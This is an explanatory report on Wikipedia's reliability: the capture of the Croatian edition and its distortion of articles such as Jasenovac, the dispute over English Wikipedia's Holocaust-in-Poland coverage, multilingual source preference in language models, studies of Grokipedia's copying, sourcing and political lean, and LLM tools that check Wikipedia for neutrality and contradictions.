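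The Croatian edition's founders gradually left between 2005 and 2007. One of the administrators who replaced them was for a time practically the only active "bureaucrat", the rank that can appoint and remove administrators. Newcomers could then be promoted only if they got on with his circle. A second administrator built a personal following, made decisions in private chats on Discord and Telegram, and got friends appointed as administrators and checkusers. Checkusers can see the IP addresses behind accounts and are normally the ones who catch sockpuppets. According to one interviewee, a checkuser from this group later fabricated data to make the administrator look innocent. The group also used sockpuppets to rig elections for administrators.

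Few written rules limited what they could do. As late as June 2021, the edition's page on administrators gave no procedure for removing one, and the edition had no policy on when they could block people. One editor recalled an administrator blocking someone who had pointed out the site's far-right bias, on the grounds that this was hate speech. Another editor said administrators repeatedly deleted edits on LGBT subjects over points of language or style.

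### What happened to the articles

The best-known example is the article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by the Ustasha, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia as a Nazi puppet state during the Second World War. More than 83,000 people died there, mostly Serbs, Roma and Jews. The English, German, French and Spanish Wikipedias called it a concentration and extermination camp, but between 2017 and 2020 Croatian Wikipedia called it a "collection and labor camp".

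Milekić (2018), in *Croatian-language Wikipedia*, reported that one of the article's main sources was a book by Igor Vukić, who was secretary of an association that claims only about 1,500 people died at Jasenovac under the Ustasha, mostly of illness. The article repeated his conclusions without page numbers and cited newspaper reviews of the book instead. A reader who checked the footnotes would have found real newspaper articles about a real book and might have taken the claims as verified.

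For a few months, the article on Gdansk stated that Poles had committed genocide against the German minority before Germany invaded Poland in 1939. Smallbones's *Croatian Wikipedia* (2021) reports that the administrators played down UN war crimes convictions of Croatians who had fought in the Yugoslav wars of the 1990s. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* adds that articles said the European Union had tricked Croatians into joining.

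Most of the encyclopedia had nothing to do with these subjects. In 2011, experts compared 250 randomly chosen Croatian Wikipedia articles with those in the national encyclopedia and judged 91% of them neutral and only 2% not neutral. That was early in the group's control, and the articles may have gotten worse later. But a developer who checked a random sample of an edition controlled by such a group could easily miss the problem, because articles on rivers and chemistry would far outnumber those on the Ustasha.

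### What ended it

Editors had been complaining about Croatian Wikipedia since about 2007, and the press since 2010. In 2013 Croatia's education minister told students not to use it. Editors of other Wikipedias discussed the complaints on the projects' shared website, but for years this changed little.

In November 2020, editors there voted to ban Kubura, an administrator who had used about 80 sockpuppets, from all Wikimedia sites. Several of his allies lost their powers the following March. Volunteers voted for the ban, although The Record's headline attributes it to the Wikimedia Foundation. According to The Record, the foundation got involved only after the sockpuppets came to light. Outsiders can deal with fake accounts more easily than with slanted history, because they don't have to read Croatian or know about Jasenovac to see that one person has voted several times.

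The foundation published its assessment in June 2021, after most of the removals. The assessment, written anonymously by an outside expert and native speaker, concluded that the group had intentionally distorted articles to match the views of Croatia's radical right. It recommended choosing administrators jointly with the neighboring editions and considering a merger with the Serbo-Croatian edition, and warned that the banned administrators might return under new names. A foundation official told Smallbones that the foundation "did not adequately understand" some of the risks of having separate editions.

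The group's control lasted at least nine years, and repairs continued after it ended. Contributors were rewriting articles in 2021. In 2022 a newer administrator told Kharazian and colleagues that fighting vandalism left little time for other work, such as developing rules. A policy on blocking was still a proposal that October.

### Why the Serbian edition escaped

Having few editors doesn't by itself explain the takeover. Since 2016 the Croatian edition has averaged 181 active editors a month, compared with 44 for the Bosnian edition and 40 for the Serbo-Croatian one, yet nobody captured the two smaller editions. Kharazian and colleagues suggest that those editions weren't worth capturing. Both had fewer readers, and the Serbo-Croatian edition attracted people who were tired of nationalist arguments.

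Serbian Wikipedia had about as many readers as the Croatian edition and was as tempting a target, but its founders shared power early. One of them recalled making people administrators after a month of editing and bureaucrats after two. This kept any single group from controlling appointments, though it also meant that a nationalist could get promoted as easily as anyone else. Another editor described the community as split about evenly between liberals and right-wingers. The edition also adopted rules for removing administrators and required voters to have had an account for at least three months, which made it harder to win elections with sockpuppets. A local Wikimedia organization brought in newcomers and outside attention.

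The explanation is plausible, but it rests largely on comparing two editions that differed in many ways. Serbian Wikipedia also had 318 active editors a month, and the interviewees already knew how the events they described had turned out. The foundation's report pointed to possible far-right editing on Serbian Wikipedia too, and Kharazian and colleagues say that all four editions contain some nationalist bias. But Serbian editors could still argue about such bias without a single faction deciding who was allowed to take part.

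### The charge against English Wikipedia

English Wikipedia has far more editors than Croatian Wikipedia and well-developed rules for administrators, but Grabowski and Klein (2023) argue that a small group had skewed its coverage of Poland for about a decade. For *Wikipedia’s Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust*, the two historians examined 25 articles and nearly 300 discussion and procedural pages. They named 11 accounts, some no longer active, and accused them of exaggerating how much Poles had helped Jews, minimizing Polish antisemitism and blaming Jews for their own persecution.

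There is strong evidence that English Wikipedia's articles on the Holocaust in Poland contained serious errors. From 2004 to 2019, it falsely claimed that the Germans had killed 200,000 people at a camp in Warsaw and that the camp had gas chambers in a railway tunnel. From 2008 or 2009 until at least May 2022, another article claimed that the Germans had executed thousands of Poles solely for saving Jews. Research from the 1980s and 1990s put the number closer to 800, and later historians put it lower still.

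The English Wikipedia article on the village of Białka shows how such an error can go uncorrected. German forces executed 96 men there in 1942, and the article said they did so because villagers had helped Jews. It cited a Polish book from 1981, but the cited pages say the killings were a reprisal for helping partisans. To discover this, an English-speaking editor would have had to find the book and read Polish. Polish Wikipedia, whose readers could check such a book more easily, had the correct explanation.

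The evidence about who was responsible, and why, is more mixed. Grabowski and Klein calculated that the accused editors had written 67% of the article on the history of the Jews in Poland. The tool they used counts characters, including those in citations, so it measures how much the editors contributed, not whether they did so honestly. Their footnotes show that an editor outside the group made the original claim about thousands of executions, and someone without an account added the later wording. The accused editors may have protected the claim afterwards, which is a different accusation from inventing it.

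The accused editors denied distorting history and disputed the paper's account of their edits. Grabowski had a personal stake in the wider dispute because groups with Polish public funding had backed a lawsuit against him over his research. That is a reason to check his examples, though most rely on published scholarship that other historians can look up. Nathan TeBlunthuis, who reviewed the paper for The Signpost, accepted its central finding that the articles had been systematically misleading.

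### A ruling on manners and sources

The Arbitration Committee opened a case in response to the paper. It ruled only on how editors had behaved, as it had in its cases on Israel and Palestine. Bri (2023), in *Final decision in "World War II and the history of Jews in Poland"*, reports that the committee took no position on the history or on whether the paper was accurate. Klein criticized this policy of not ruling on content.

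In May 2023 the committee barred three editors from the topic, with the right to appeal after a year. According to JTA, two had been accused of distortion, while the third had tried to correct the distortions but had been uncivil. During the case, the committee also blocked one of the accounts Grabowski and Klein had named, because its owner had another account on their list, which administrators had blocked in 2011.

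A ruling of this kind doesn't correct what an article says about Białka, and it can remove people who would have corrected it. But the committee also tightened a rule on sources, which could help. If someone removes a source on this topic that isn't an academic work or an article from a reputable institution, nobody may put it back without first getting agreement. A deadlock normally favors the older version of an article, but under this rule it keeps the source out.

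The rule helps only once somebody has noticed a bad source, and noticing was the main difficulty in the Polish case. In the Croatian case, plenty of people could see what was wrong with the Jasenovac article, including millions of Serbian and Bosnian speakers, but the administrators could block anyone who tried to fix it. A large community protects well against that kind of takeover, but it does much less for an obscure article that only a handful of people edit. The Warsaw falsehood lasted 15 years on the largest Wikipedia, until two editors rewrote the article in 2019.

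Developers copied Wikipedia while some of this was still going on. The first LLaMA, for example, was trained partly on the English and Croatian editions from the summer of 2022. The Croatian group had lost power by then, but in May of that year the English article still contained the claim about thousands of executions. Nobody seems to have tested whether LLaMA or any other model repeats these errors.

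### What models do when sources in different languages conflict

Suppose a chatbot were given the 2018 Croatian and English Wikipedia articles on Jasenovac and asked what kind of camp it was. A careful answer would mention that the articles disagree and explain why the English one was better supported. Experiments suggest that models often just choose one source, and that the language of the question affects which one they choose.

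*Faux Polyglot* (2024) tested six models by giving them documents in two languages. On average, 42% of answers came from the document in the question's language and 30% from the one in the other language. Another 9% used both, and the rest used neither. When the documents contradicted each other on a specific point, the models followed the one in the question's language 35% of the time and the one in the other language 12% of the time.

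*Not All Languages are Equal* (2024) describes a similar test with conflicting answers in many languages. The researchers measured how closely each model's output matched each candidate answer by counting shared three-character sequences. Models again favored answers in the language of the question, but overall they favored English most, followed for most models by other Indo-European languages such as French and Spanish.

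A model may also make poorer use of a foreign-language document even when nothing contradicts it. In *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a model called Aya answered 39% of Japanese questions correctly with no document and 68% with a helpful document in Japanese. With a helpful document in another language, it answered 43% correctly in Japanese and another 12% correctly but in the wrong language. So the model had often understood the foreign document but did not always answer in the user's language. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) reports the same preference in citations. Models tended to cite evidence in the language of the question, and in more than half of cases they cited the right document most accurately when it was in that language and all the others were in English.

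If someone asked about Jasenovac in Croatian, a model would tend to favor the captured edition because it matches the language of the question, but also the accurate one because it is in English. If someone asked about Białka in English, both habits would favor the false English article over the correct Polish one. The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may weigh sources better. Researchers could check by translating both Jasenovac articles, so that each account exists in both languages, and then swapping which account appears in which language. If a model's answer changes with the swap, it depends on the language of the articles rather than the evidence in them.

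Models can also give different answers in different languages when they have no documents to read. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, wrote multiple-choice questions about 251 disputed territories in the languages of the countries that claim them, 49 languages in all. In many cases, a model's answer depended on the language. For a territory claimed by China, the Philippines and Vietnam, a model might name a different country depending on whether the question was in Chinese, Tagalog or Vietnamese. The answers also shifted when the researchers reworded the instructions. The experiment didn't test where the models had learned these answers, and each country's newspapers and schoolbooks are at least as likely a source as its Wikipedia.

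### When a second edition helps

Comparing language editions would have immediately exposed the problem with the Croatian article on Jasenovac, since several other editions described Jasenovac as a concentration and extermination camp. But following the majority is a poor rule. If every other edition had copied the English story about Białka, the rule would have favored that story over the correct Polish account.

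Comparing editions is reliable only to the extent that they are independent of one another. Suppose three editions each have a one in ten chance of repeating the false story about Białka. All three will repeat it one time in 1,000 if their editors work independently, but one time in ten if two of the articles are translations of the third. In the second case, a model that counts them as three sources will be far too confident. Translation is common in small editions, and Uzbek Wikipedia, for example, acquired citations this way. Errors in the English edition are the most likely to spread, because editors in other languages often consult it even when they write their own articles.

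Language editions also disagree for reasons other than capture. An earlier study that Kharazian and colleagues cite compared articles on Srebrenica, where the Bosnian Serb army massacred Bosniaks in 1995. The Dutch article focused on the "fall" of the town and the English one on the "massacre", which are different parts of the same events. The Croatian and Bosnian articles called it genocide. Only an early Serbian version played down the killings, as the Croatian article on Jasenovac did. The Croatian article on Srebrenica is also a reason not to ignore a captured edition altogether, because nationalist editors have little reason to minimize crimes that another country's forces committed.

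Software can find differences between editions, but it can't easily identify which ones matter. *Uncovering Differences in Persuasive Language in Russian versus English Wikipedia* (Li, Panasyuk and Callison-Burch, 2024) used GPT-4 to look for persuasive language in 22,046 pairs of articles. On a scale from 0 to 1, the article on Russia's occupation of the Kherson region scored 0.95 in Russian and 0.65 in English. An article on a wave of Israeli-Palestinian violence scored 0.45 in Russian and 0.86 in English. These scores could help a person decide which articles to read, but they would probably miss a phrase like "collection and labor camp", which misleads because it sounds dull.

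The footnotes are a better guide to which edition to believe. The Croatian article on Jasenovac disagreed with the others and cited almost no scholarship, and together these were good reasons to distrust it. An edition that disagrees with the rest but cites better historians may be the only accurate one. A model can compare footnotes only if it receives them with the text, and developers often remove them.

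*Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems* (2025) proposes, as part of a remedy, translating every document into the user's language before the model reads it. This would reduce the advantage a document gets from its language alone. The Polish account of Białka would then have a fairer chance of being used to answer a question in English, but so would the Croatian account of Jasenovac. Unless the software labeled that account as Croatian Wikipedia's, the model would have no indication that it came from an edition with a history of control by a small group.

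## Grokipedia: an attempt to replace Wikipedia with an AI-written encyclopedia

A second encyclopedia is a useful check on Wikipedia only if it doesn't repeat Wikipedia's mistakes. Translated articles often repeat them, and so do many articles in Grokipedia, an English-language encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched on October 27, 2025. Grok, xAI's language model, writes the articles. Musk had called Wikipedia an "extension of legacy media propaganda". The day after the launch, he promised that Grokipedia would far exceed it in "breadth, depth and accuracy", as Tuquero (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

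Anyone who distrusts Wikipedia's editors might want a chatbot to consult Grokipedia for a second opinion. Whether that would help depends on how much of Grokipedia is copied from Wikipedia.

### How Grok writes and corrects articles

Grok started from Wikipedia's text. According to Adair's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026), Musk said programmers had told Grok to go through the million most popular Wikipedia articles and "add, modify, and delete". xAI has not published the full procedure, but *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) found signs that Grok looks up documents as it writes. One published article still contained the model's exchanges with its tools. Others mixed up people, including a politician and a basketball player, which could easily happen if a search for a name returned pages about both.

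Readers can't edit the articles, but registered users can highlight a passage and suggest a change, which Grok approves or rejects with a written explanation. In the first few months, the median suggestion got a decision in about three minutes. Each article has a public log of these suggestions.

On Wikipedia, Tern88 could undo Quayside's sentence about the Port Ellery riot and ask other editors to judge between them, but on Grokipedia both would have to appeal to Grok, the program that wrote the article. By early 2026, Grok was proposing most of the changes as well as approving them, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026).

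### What Grok copied and what it rewrote

Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis downloaded nearly all of Grokipedia within three days of its launch. In *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025), they compared 883,858 of its articles with the matching Wikipedia articles. Grokipedia had only about 12% as many articles as English Wikipedia, but the matching articles received roughly 69% of English Wikipedia's page views in October.

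They found that 56% of the articles carried a notice saying the content was adapted from Wikipedia, whose Creative Commons license lets anyone reuse its text with credit. To measure how closely the articles resembled Wikipedia's, they split each one into overlapping 250-token chunks, turned each chunk into an embedding and compared it with the closest chunk of the matching Wikipedia article. The average similarity was 0.90 for articles with the notice and 0.77 for the rest.

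The score of 0.77 is based on embeddings, which mostly capture what a passage is about, so it doesn't mean that Grok copied 77% of the words. An article that changed "crowd" to "mob" throughout would still score very high. Articles without the notice can also contain copied text. The article on India's Mejia Thermal Power Station had no notice, but its opening matched Wikipedia's word for word, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996".

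Grok was more likely to rewrite articles on topics that Wikipedia's editors argue about. Of 2,056 articles on topics that Wikipedia classes as controversial, 93% lacked the notice, compared with 44% of all articles. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency with a statistical model that considered several features of a page at once. Grok was more likely to rewrite pages that had many references or that editors had recently been reverting. After accounting for those features, it was less likely to rewrite heavily viewed pages.

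So Grokipedia often keeps Wikipedia's editorial choices on uncontroversial subjects, but readers are more likely to get Grok's version of those choices on contested ones.

### Which sources it added

Grokipedia's articles are much longer than Wikipedia's and cite about twice as many sources in total. Triedman and Mantzarlis checked those sources against Wikipedia's perennial sources list. They found that 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles cited at least one blacklisted source, compared with 0.6% of Wikipedia's. Among Grokipedia's articles on controversial topics, 21.7% did.

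This comparison judges sources by Wikipedia's own ratings, so Wikipedia was bound to do well. Someone who considers the ratings political could take the same numbers as evidence that Grok had ignored a biased list. Length also accounts for part of the gap, because an article with twice as many citations has more chances to include a blacklisted source. But blacklisted sources were nearly four times as common in Grokipedia even as a share of all citations.

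The second measure was a set of scores from 0 to 1 that other researchers had made by combining several experts' ratings of news sites. Sites scoring 0.6 or higher received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Sites scoring 0.2 or lower received three times as large a share of Grokipedia's citations as of Wikipedia's, but that share was only 0.03%, or 12,522 links. These links included 42 to the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and 34 to the conspiracy site InfoWars, neither of which Wikipedia cited.

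The two sets of ratings agree, so it is harder to blame the result on Wikipedia's politics alone. But professional raters may share some of the editors' assumptions, and neither list covers most of the sources the two encyclopedias cite. Counting links also doesn't show how an article uses them. An article about Stormfront may reasonably link to Stormfront. But Grokipedia's article on the "Clinton body count", a conspiracy theory about deaths among the Clintons' associates, cited InfoWars's lists of deaths as grounds for further scrutiny, with no warning about the site's reliability.

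Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, which supplies Wikipedia's content to companies. Triedman and Mantzarlis disclose this in the paper and say the work was independent. They also published their code and the articles they downloaded, so a skeptic can repeat the count with different ratings.

### Is it to the right of Wikipedia?

Five studies published in 2026 compared the politics of Grokipedia and Wikipedia. They measured different things, from the newspapers an article cites to its tone toward a politician.

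*Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?* (Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles on six subjects that divide Americans, including abortion, gun control and immigration. A program trained on newspaper articles scored each sentence from 0 (left) to 1 (right). Most articles in both encyclopedias leaned left on average, but Grokipedia's were further right on all six subjects, reaching about 0.6 on gun control and cannabis. Grokipedia also tended to put right-leaning sentences nearer the top of the page, where people are more likely to read them.

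Six pairs of articles is a small sample, and the program's labels need careful interpretation. It gave the label "left-leaning" to a sentence reporting that the Sandy Hook school shooting killed 20 children and six adults, and "right-leaning" to one about the Czech Republic adding armed self-defense to its charter of rights. Both sentences only state facts, so the scores may reflect which facts each encyclopedia included (a question of due weight) more than how it worded them.

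A much larger study, by Saeedeh Mohammadi and Taha Yasseri, covered nearly 18,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited articles. According to Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026), Grok had extensively rewritten 66% of them. Both encyclopedias mostly cited left-leaning news outlets, and their overall leanings were similar, but Grokipedia cited more right-leaning outlets on religion, history, literature and art.

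The other three studies concentrated wholly or partly on people. In February, Hadad and colleagues used a language model to pick out sentences that praised the subject or dwelt on controversy in the introductions of 374 pairs of Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles on American politics, world affairs and conspiracy theories. Articles that had more of either kind of sentence in Wikipedia tended to have more in Grokipedia too, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.65. But for a group of articles on American subjects, including Donald Trump, Marco Rubio, Pete Hegseth and the conservative policy plan Project 2025, Grokipedia's introductions had more praise and less controversy than Wikipedia's.

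The July audit by Vlahos and colleagues compared Wikipedia's articles on 1,394 government members with Grokipedia's. The four language models it used rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased for or against the subject, compared with 29.7% of Wikipedia's. Grok, one of the four, also rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia, but by a smaller margin than the others did.

Grokipedia's articles were more favorable to politicians whose parties were on the economic right and less favorable to those whose parties supported LGBT equality. Politicians' ideology explained 22% of the variation in how favorably Grokipedia covered them, compared with 6% for Wikipedia.

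The models' instructions defined neutrality much as Wikipedia's own policy does, which might have biased the comparison. To check, Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition and repeated the ratings for 100 pairs, and 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same. The lack of human ratings for comparison is a more serious problem.

In November, Koch and Posztos used their program for estimating a writer's politics to compare the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 American politicians. In the February copies, 89% of Republicans' biographies seemed to have a more conservative author in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia. Democrats' biographies differed little on average, with 53% seeming more conservative in Grokipedia. The averages in November were almost the same as in February, even though xAI had apparently rewritten much of the site in March.

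For example, both encyclopedias report that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law against most abortions in 2019, but Grokipedia's sentence begins by calling him "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The program estimated the probability that the author supports conservatives at almost zero for Wikipedia's sentence and almost one for Grokipedia's. Such a large change from a few words suggests that the program's estimate for any single sentence is unreliable, though the average over thousands of sentences can still be informative.

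Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia widens the political gap between articles about liberals and conservatives instead of favoring a party. They compared how liberal or conservative each article's author seemed with a standard score based on the politician's votes in Congress, which runs from roughly −1 for the most liberal to +1 for the most conservative. For the same difference in score, the author's apparent politics shifted about twice as much in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia. A model might produce this pattern if it wrote about each politician the way that politician's supporters would.

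"Stretches" is fair, but it makes the result sound more symmetrical than it is. Their formula for the average difference between the two encyclopedias is:

shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

A conservative politician with a score of +0.5 shifts right by about 0.18, while a liberal one at −0.5 shifts left by only about 0.05. The shift is zero at about −0.3, well to the left of center. Grokipedia therefore moves the two ends apart and the middle to the right.

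The biographies of 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent heavily shifted only slightly more than those of 31 Republicans in similar races without its money (0.172 against 0.156), and the difference could easily be chance. This rules out a large bonus for the candidates Musk backed, but his political interests could still have influenced Grok's politics in general.

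The studies broadly agree that Grokipedia treats at least some conservative subjects more sympathetically than Wikipedia does. Their findings about the left seem to conflict, since the July audit found harsher treatment of socially liberal politicians while the November study found that the most liberal biographies moved further left. Both could be right, because an article can sound more liberal and still be less favorable to its subject. This could happen if, for example, Grok added both a long account of a senator's case for gun control and a list of the senator's scandals.

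These studies all measure how much Grokipedia differs from Wikipedia, so none of them shows which encyclopedia is more accurate. A shift to the right would be an improvement wherever Wikipedia had been unfair to conservatives. To find out where that is the case, someone would have to take the passages that differ and check them against good sources.

### Five months without corrections

On April 24, 2026, Grok stopped reviewing suggested corrections, and xAI didn't announce it. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 articles with suggested edits. They found no decisions from the three months before their August report, and 13,002 suggestions were still pending. They also compared archived copies of about 480 articles from before and after April 24 and found no changes to the text.

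As a test, they suggested adding that Musk's rocket company SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June, which nobody disputes. Other users had been suggesting the same thing since the day after the sale. All of these suggestions stayed in the queue.

Grokipedia's logs of suggested edits had already become unreliable after xAI rewrote the site in March. The rewrite removed many of the passages that users had highlighted, and the software relabeled some approved suggestions as rejected. Nine of ten early changes to the article on the actress Prunella Scales now appear as rejections, although the article seems to include them. Wikipedia's revision histories, by contrast, reliably show what changed.

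DiResta has a personal reason to be critical of Grokipedia. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, she writes that its original article about her repeated a false claim that her Stanford team had censored 22 million tweets. But anyone could see the unanswered suggestions, so the evidence for the freeze doesn't depend on her opinion of the site.

Grokipedia began accepting suggestions again around September 30. Two days later, Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, reported on ten countries whose leaders had changed since April. Grokipedia's articles on eight of them still listed the wrong head of government. The article on the United Kingdom named Keir Starmer as prime minister, though Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Wikipedia's editors had updated their article the day Burnham took over.

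### How often other chatbots cite it

Grokipedia also reaches people through other companies' chatbots. DiResta and Robertson quote a March 2026 analysis by Ahrefs, a firm that sells search-marketing tools, which found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, mostly in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. The analysis also found roughly 25 million citations of Wikipedia, about 70 times as many.

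The ratio is more informative than either total, because the totals depend on how many questions Ahrefs examined. But the ratio doesn't show which subjects the citations were about. If chatbots mostly cited Grokipedia on politics, or on little-known people with no Wikipedia article, its influence on those subjects could be much greater than one part in 70.

Software may account for much of the site's readership too. Similarweb, which measures web traffic, estimated that Grokipedia had 6.7 million visits in June 2026. The site's counter shows more than 83 million views of its article on Barack Obama since launch. Unless traffic was far heavier in the early months, many of those views probably came from automated programs.

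Developers can also train models on Grokipedia. The Qwen3 experiment by Elbouanani and colleagues showed that this can change a model's politics, but it is unknown whether any widely used chatbot got its politics from Grokipedia.

### How much does a rewritten copy add?

Suppose Wikipedia states that striking dockworkers started the Port Ellery riot, and Grok copies the sentence into Grokipedia. A chatbot that looks up both encyclopedias will find two pages that agree, but they amount to one source, like an article and its translation. The chatbot can't tell this from the citations, because Grokipedia rarely cites Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis found only 445 links to Wikipedia and its sister sites, about one in every 100,000 citations.

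Rewriting the sentence doesn't make it independent either. The rewritten sentence would add some evidence if Grok had checked the claim against the police inquiry and the newspapers and would have changed it if they contradicted it. Grokipedia's articles are labeled as fact-checked by Grok, but the errors people have found make the label hard to trust. Saeed and Razniewski rated 79.1% of the claims they checked in Grokipedia as true and 1.8% as false. For their own experimental encyclopedia, written by a language model, the figures were 86.0% and 0.8%.

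Grokipedia is more useful when it adds something Wikipedia lacks, and Grok is good at finding such material. Adair, a journalism professor who founded PolitiFact, found that Grokipedia's article about him included details from obscure websites. He also thought Grok could bring balance to articles that need it. Wikipedia's article about him had no errors, but it covered trivial events and contained no criticism of his work. DiResta and Robertson say many of Grokipedia's articles are thorough and well structured.

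The same article about Adair was 5,600 words long, eight times the length of Wikipedia's, and he counted 32 errors in it. A separate article attributed his journalism career to a baseball player with the same name who died in 2002. The extra length brought both useful details and errors, so a chatbot shouldn't treat an addition as accurate just because Grokipedia includes it.

Some of the claims Grokipedia adds to Wikipedia's text are poorly sourced. In the article on the Canadian singer Feist, Grok copied Wikipedia's text and added that her father had died in May 2021. PolitiFact followed the footnote to a 2017 list of the best Canadian indie rock songs, which couldn't have reported a death four years later. Grokipedia also contained 1,050 links to conversations that people had held with Grok on Musk's social network, X, so Grok was citing its own output. One of these conversations was the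 source for a sentence about the former Belgian prime minister Guy Verhofstadt. The user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him, and Grok described some of what it found as speculative.

Academic sources would be a more promising addition. Nineteen of Grokipedia's 100 most-cited websites were academic, compared with two of Wikipedia's. But *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) concluded that Grokipedia relied less on peer-reviewed research than Wikipedia did, according to a summary by Eibl and colleagues. Both findings can be true because a list of top websites doesn't show which papers on them are peer-reviewed, and it leaves out most citations.

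Disagreement between the encyclopedias can be a useful warning. If Wikipedia blames the dockworkers and Grokipedia blames the police, a chatbot has a reason to read the inquiry's report. But sometimes they disagree only because one page is older, as with Starmer and Burnham.

Researchers could use existing data to measure how independent the rewritten articles are of Wikipedia. They would collect factual errors that were in Wikipedia on October 28, 2025, and that its editors have since corrected, then look for the same errors in the copy of Grokipedia that Triedman and Mantzarlis published. If Grok's rewritten articles repeated nine out of ten of these errors, their agreement with Wikipedia would be almost no evidence that a claim is true. If they repeated only two or three out of ten, Grok must have checked more than the known cases suggest, and a chatbot could reasonably give that agreement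 some weight.

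## Can language models check Wikipedia? Tests on neutrality and contradictions

Researchers have also used language models to check Wikipedia's articles directly, rather than comparing them with Grokipedia's. The models look for loaded wording, statements that contradict each other, and footnotes that don't support the text. They find real errors, but people still have to weed out many false alarms. An article slanted only by its editors' choice of sources could pass all of these checks.

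### Spotting and repairing biased sentences

In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could apply Wikipedia's neutrality policy. They used sentences that editors had rewritten between 2004 and 2019 to make them more neutral, counting each original as biased and each rewrite as neutral. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-Medium to classify a balanced sample of 300.

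The models were right 58% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and the best combination of model and instructions reached 64%. Giving them the text of the policy or ten examples made no significant difference. GPT-3.5 labeled too many sentences biased, and Mistral-Medium labeled too few. All three models are long out of date, so these scores are weak evidence about current ones. The task is also hard for people. In an earlier study, crowdworkers shown a biased sentence identified the biased word only 37% of the time.

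One of GPT-4's mistakes is especially relevant to contested topics. It labeled as biased a sentence reporting that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite, explaining that "hypocrite" was an opinion stated as fact. But the sentence attributed the insult to the advertisement. GPT-4 missed the difference between stating a claim in Wikipedia's voice and attributing it to a source, which is what editors of the Gaza article fought over.

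The researchers also had GPT-4 rewrite 200 biased sentences. One began "Unfortunately, this language is rarely used by residents of Java" and gave the reason that people there thought it outdated. The human editor replaced "Unfortunately" with "Nowadays" and changed nothing else. GPT-4 also removed "Unfortunately", but it changed the explanation too. In one version, it wrote that the language was "possibly" rare because people saw it as outdated. In another, it replaced that reason with "changes in linguistic preferences". Neither change was needed for neutrality, and a source that supported the original explanation might not support the new ones.

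Ashkinaze and colleagues scored the rewrites by comparing which words GPT-4 and the editor removed, ignoring common words such as "they". In the Java sentence, the editor removed only "unfortunately", while GPT-4's first version also removed "especially" and "think". That version made 100% of the editor's deletions, but only a third of its deletions matched the editor's. Across all the rewrites, the averages were 79% and 37%.

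Even so, when 147 crowdworkers compared rewrites without knowing who had written them, they chose GPT-4's as more neutral 70% of the time and more fluent 61%. The better grammar may have swayed them. They also judged the sentences without the sources, so they couldn't tell whether "possibly" was accurate.

### Why agreement with editors is the wrong test

The 64% and 79% scores treat the editors' decisions as the right answers. That makes sense for a tool meant to imitate editors, but not for one meant to check them. In another sentence from the study, a clinic offering herbal medicine "can treat" many conditions. The editor changed this to "treats", which strengthened the claim. GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat" in one version, which seems more neutral, but the scoring counts any departure from the editor's version against the model.

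Suppose editors judged 10 out of 100 sentences wrongly. A model that judged every sentence correctly would agree with them on 90, while a model that repeated all their mistakes would agree on 100. A developer who picked the model that agreed with editors more often would get the one that can't find any of their mistakes.

Researchers could avoid this by introducing the faults themselves. They could start with articles that readers of differing politics consider fair, remove one side's strongest evidence from half of them, and test whether a model can identify the altered articles and describe what is missing. The researchers would know what they had removed, so they wouldn't need Wikipedia's editors to supply the answers. This would also test balance, whereas Ashkinaze and colleagues studied only wording.

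### Searching for contradictions

Contradictions are easier to judge than neutrality, because if two statements can't both be true, at least one is wrong, whatever anyone's politics. For example, Wikipedia's article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gave his colleague Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but according to the article on Costa, he was born in February 1902, so he turned 34 in 1936.

Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, built a program called CLAIRE to find such conflicts. It works roughly like this:

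1. A language model splits a passage into short statements that can stand alone, such as one giving Costa's age in 1936.
2. The program searches English Wikipedia's text, tables and summary boxes for related passages and ranks the results by relevance.
3. The model reads them and decides what to search for next, for up to ten steps. It can also look up how two people with the same name differ, or get an explanation of a technical term.
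4. The model scores the statement from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to contradict something else, and a person reviews the evidence.

Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 statements drawn at random from a November 2024 copy of English Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of those, or 3.3% of the sample, contradicted something elsewhere in Wikipedia. The researchers call 3.3% a minimum because CLAIRE misses some contradictions, but they calculate that sampling error could put the true figure as low as 1.6%. Some of the 23 statements may be correct and the passages they contradict wrong, so 3.3% isn't the share of statements that are wrong.

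To measure how well the program works without human help, the researchers built a test set of 955 statements, choosing ones that seemed likely to have a contradiction. They labeled some themselves and hired 17 people with graduate degrees to help. These annotators read arguments for and against each contradiction and spent an average of 6.5 minutes per statement. The final set had 331 contradictions, more than half of them numerical. Many of the numerical ones were off by one, often in a date.

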